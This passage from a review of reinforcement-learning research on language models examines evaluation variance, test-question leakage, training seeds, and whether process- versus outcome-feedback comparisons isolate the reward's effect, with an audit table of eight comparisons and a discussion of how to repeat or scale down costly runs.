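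Tu and colleagues caution that some of the published scores used other measures, such as an average over 64 answers, or different sampling settings. They therefore treat the differences as evidence that scores depend on the evaluation. All 14 scores come from trained models, so the comparison doesn't show how much each model improved over its starting point.

Training can make a model attempt questions it previously left unanswered, and a test that counts missing answers as wrong could then hide a decline in accuracy. On a set of factual questions, one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning left 103. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0% after the training.

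The other problem is leaked test questions. Tu and colleagues gave models incomplete MATH-500 problems, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues did, and found signs of leakage beyond Qwen's mathematics models. Shown the first 80% of each problem, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B gave the right answer to 60.0%, compared with 2.8% for a Llama model. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model scored 3.3%. The AIME problems are much harder, which explains some of the drop, but difficulty doesn't explain Llama's low score on MATH-500.

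Based on these findings, Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that requires equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, records of unanswered questions and confidence, and at least one test with no sign of leakage. The standard covers how to measure a trained model, so it doesn't require a tuned baseline, equal training compute or a control reward.

### Why re-evaluating a model can't isolate its reward

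All three audits use finished models or published scores, and none retrains a model with a different reward. They can therefore show that a gain was too small to trust or that an evaluation understated the starting model's performance, but not what caused any gain that remains after these checks.

DeepScaleR and Open-RS3, for example, started from the same weights but scored 7.3 points apart on AIME 2024 in the re-evaluation. The difference could come from their training problems, length limits, rewards or training times. Ten evaluations of each model also don't show how much a second training run would differ from the first.

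Audits of older reinforcement learning research could go further because they had scores from several training runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues reanalyzed results on a set of Atari games and found that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty. The survey also states that comparing averages of five runs gives a false positive more than half the time. A high rate is unsurprising if the method with the higher average always counts as better, because a new method that is only as good as the old one will then seem to win about half the time.

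The audits also don't show how common these problems are. Chandak and colleagues chose papers with between 100 and more than 3,000 likes on social media, and Tu and colleagues chose widely cited models. Well-known papers may have more problems than average, because errors and lucky runs can produce the surprising results that attract attention, or they may have fewer, because more people check them. Hochlehnert and colleagues could test only models with downloadable weights, and developers who release their weights may be more careful than those who don't.

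### Eight comparisons of process and outcome feedback

Checking whether an experiment isolates the reward requires reading how its arms were trained. The next table gives the results of this check for eight comparisons from four papers published between 2022 and 2026. The papers are a convenience sample, chosen to cover different designs: the earliest comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, a small study with one run per reward, a study that uses a PRM in two ways, and a large preregistered project.

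"Not stated" means that the main text's description of the experiment doesn't give the information, although an appendix might. In the tuning column, "yes" would mean that the researchers searched for good settings for the outcome-reward arm in that comparison.

| Process feedback compared with outcome feedback | Same starting weights | Same optimizer settings | Same prompts | Training seeds | Reward cost counted | Baseline tuned | Control reward |
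|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: PRM selects steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Palandye and colleagues: share of matching steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Ye and colleagues: PRM score added to reward | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Ye and colleagues: PRM filters solutions | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Random filter |
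| Singh and colleagues: Monte-Carlo, equal updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 at low weights, 8 at the highest | No | No | Shuffled credits |
| Singh and colleagues: Monte-Carlo, equal tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5, then 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues: learned critic, equal tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 | Yes | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues: four variants, equal time | Yes | Partly | Yes | 8 | Yes | No | No |

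The comparisons meet the first three conditions in 21 of 24 cells and the other four in 10 of 32, counting any comparison with more than one seed as meeting the seed condition. Half account for the resources the reward requires, and two include a control reward. None has a tuned baseline, so none meets all seven conditions. Singh and colleagues did retune the baseline's learning rate in their experiments on prompt selection, which this audit does not cover.

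These counts cover only the comparisons in the table. Half the rows, including every comparison with more than one seed, come from one project. Repeated training is less common when counted by paper, appearing in one of four.

A row full of "yes" can also hide important differences. For example, Uesato and colleagues' two reward models selected solutions in different ways.

Tuning matters for the process reward too. Ye and colleagues added PRM scores to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.8, which they took from another paper. Accuracy fell, and they contrast this with the success of their filter. A weight tuned for their own setup might have done better, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding PRM scores is a bad idea in general.

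### The cost of repeating large runs

Papers usually justify single runs by saying that reinforcement learning takes too much compute to repeat. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains an image-editing model with a learned reward, gives this reason for reporting average scores without full confidence intervals. It did repeat the training with its own reward three times, and the average gain on one benchmark was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This shows that the new method gives consistent results, but a comparison with another reward also depends on how much that reward's results vary. Three more runs with the strongest competing reward would have provided an estimate of that variation.

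Limited compute is a weaker excuse for a poor evaluation. Testing a model ten times on AIME requires generating 300 answers but no further training. Releasing the weights and individual answers also takes little compute, and would have let Chandak and colleagues rerun the trained models instead of comparing published scores.

Some groups have repeated fairly large runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine-learning tasks, using three seeds for outcome-only reinforcement learning and three for its own method, SPICE. All six runs started from the same checkpoint and lasted 100 updates. The table gives success rates in percent.

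| Test tasks | Outcome only, three seeds | SPICE, three seeds | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training tasks | 48.0, 46.8, 48.8 | 69.2, 68.0, 68.8 | 20.8 |
| Different from the training tasks | 44.0, 42.0, 43.0 | 48.0, 47.0, 49.0 | 5.0 |

Pairing the runs by seed gives a 95% interval of 2.5 to 7.5 points for the second difference, if the paired differences are normally distributed. Three seeds were enough because the results varied so little, which a single run could not have shown. However, SPICE also maintains a bank of earlier solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward.

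*DAGent* (2026) trained six variants of an 8-billion-parameter research agent with three seeds each. The standard deviations for its own agent were below 1.6 points, and no seed reversed the ranking of its training method and GRPO on any of three benchmarks.

When researchers cannot repeat a large run, they can test the reward on smaller models. Singh and colleagues' runs averaged 53 minutes of GPU time, so a group could do more than 1,100 of them with the compute for one 1,000-GPU-hour training run. Preregistration requires almost no extra compute and prevents researchers from choosing the most favorable of many small experiments afterward.

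Another option is to test fewer rewards with more runs each. Palandye and colleagues used five runs to test five versions of their reward. Doubling the number of runs and testing only the pure process and outcome rewards would have allowed five paired seeds. Other experiments have enough runs but don't make full use of them. Wilhelm and Kao, for example, compared only the best of 27 runs for each of their five reward systems. Comparing the systems at each setting and averaging the differences would use all 135 runs and estimate the rewards' average effect more precisely.

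Some quantities can be measured without repeated training. Verma gives the example of speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. One trial was enough to estimate, to within about 2 points, how many tokens the larger model accepted, because it covered many prompts and the results varied little between them. Verma limits this argument to measurements whose error can be estimated within a single trial, and excludes gains from training. By the same reasoning, one run can show how many tokens or seconds a dense reward adds to an update, but not how much it improves the final model.

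A reward may behave differently in a larger model, which seriously limits what small experiments can show. A PRM that makes a small policy worse might help a stronger one, and a large model may need fewer continuations or write much longer solutions. Training small models of several sizes can show whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale. A laboratory could then use that trend to predict the result for a large model, record the prediction and test it with one run per reward. If the large runs differed from the prediction by far more than the variation seen in smaller models, that would be good evidence that the trend no longer held. A result close to the prediction would be weaker evidence that the trend held, since a single pair of runs could match it by chance.
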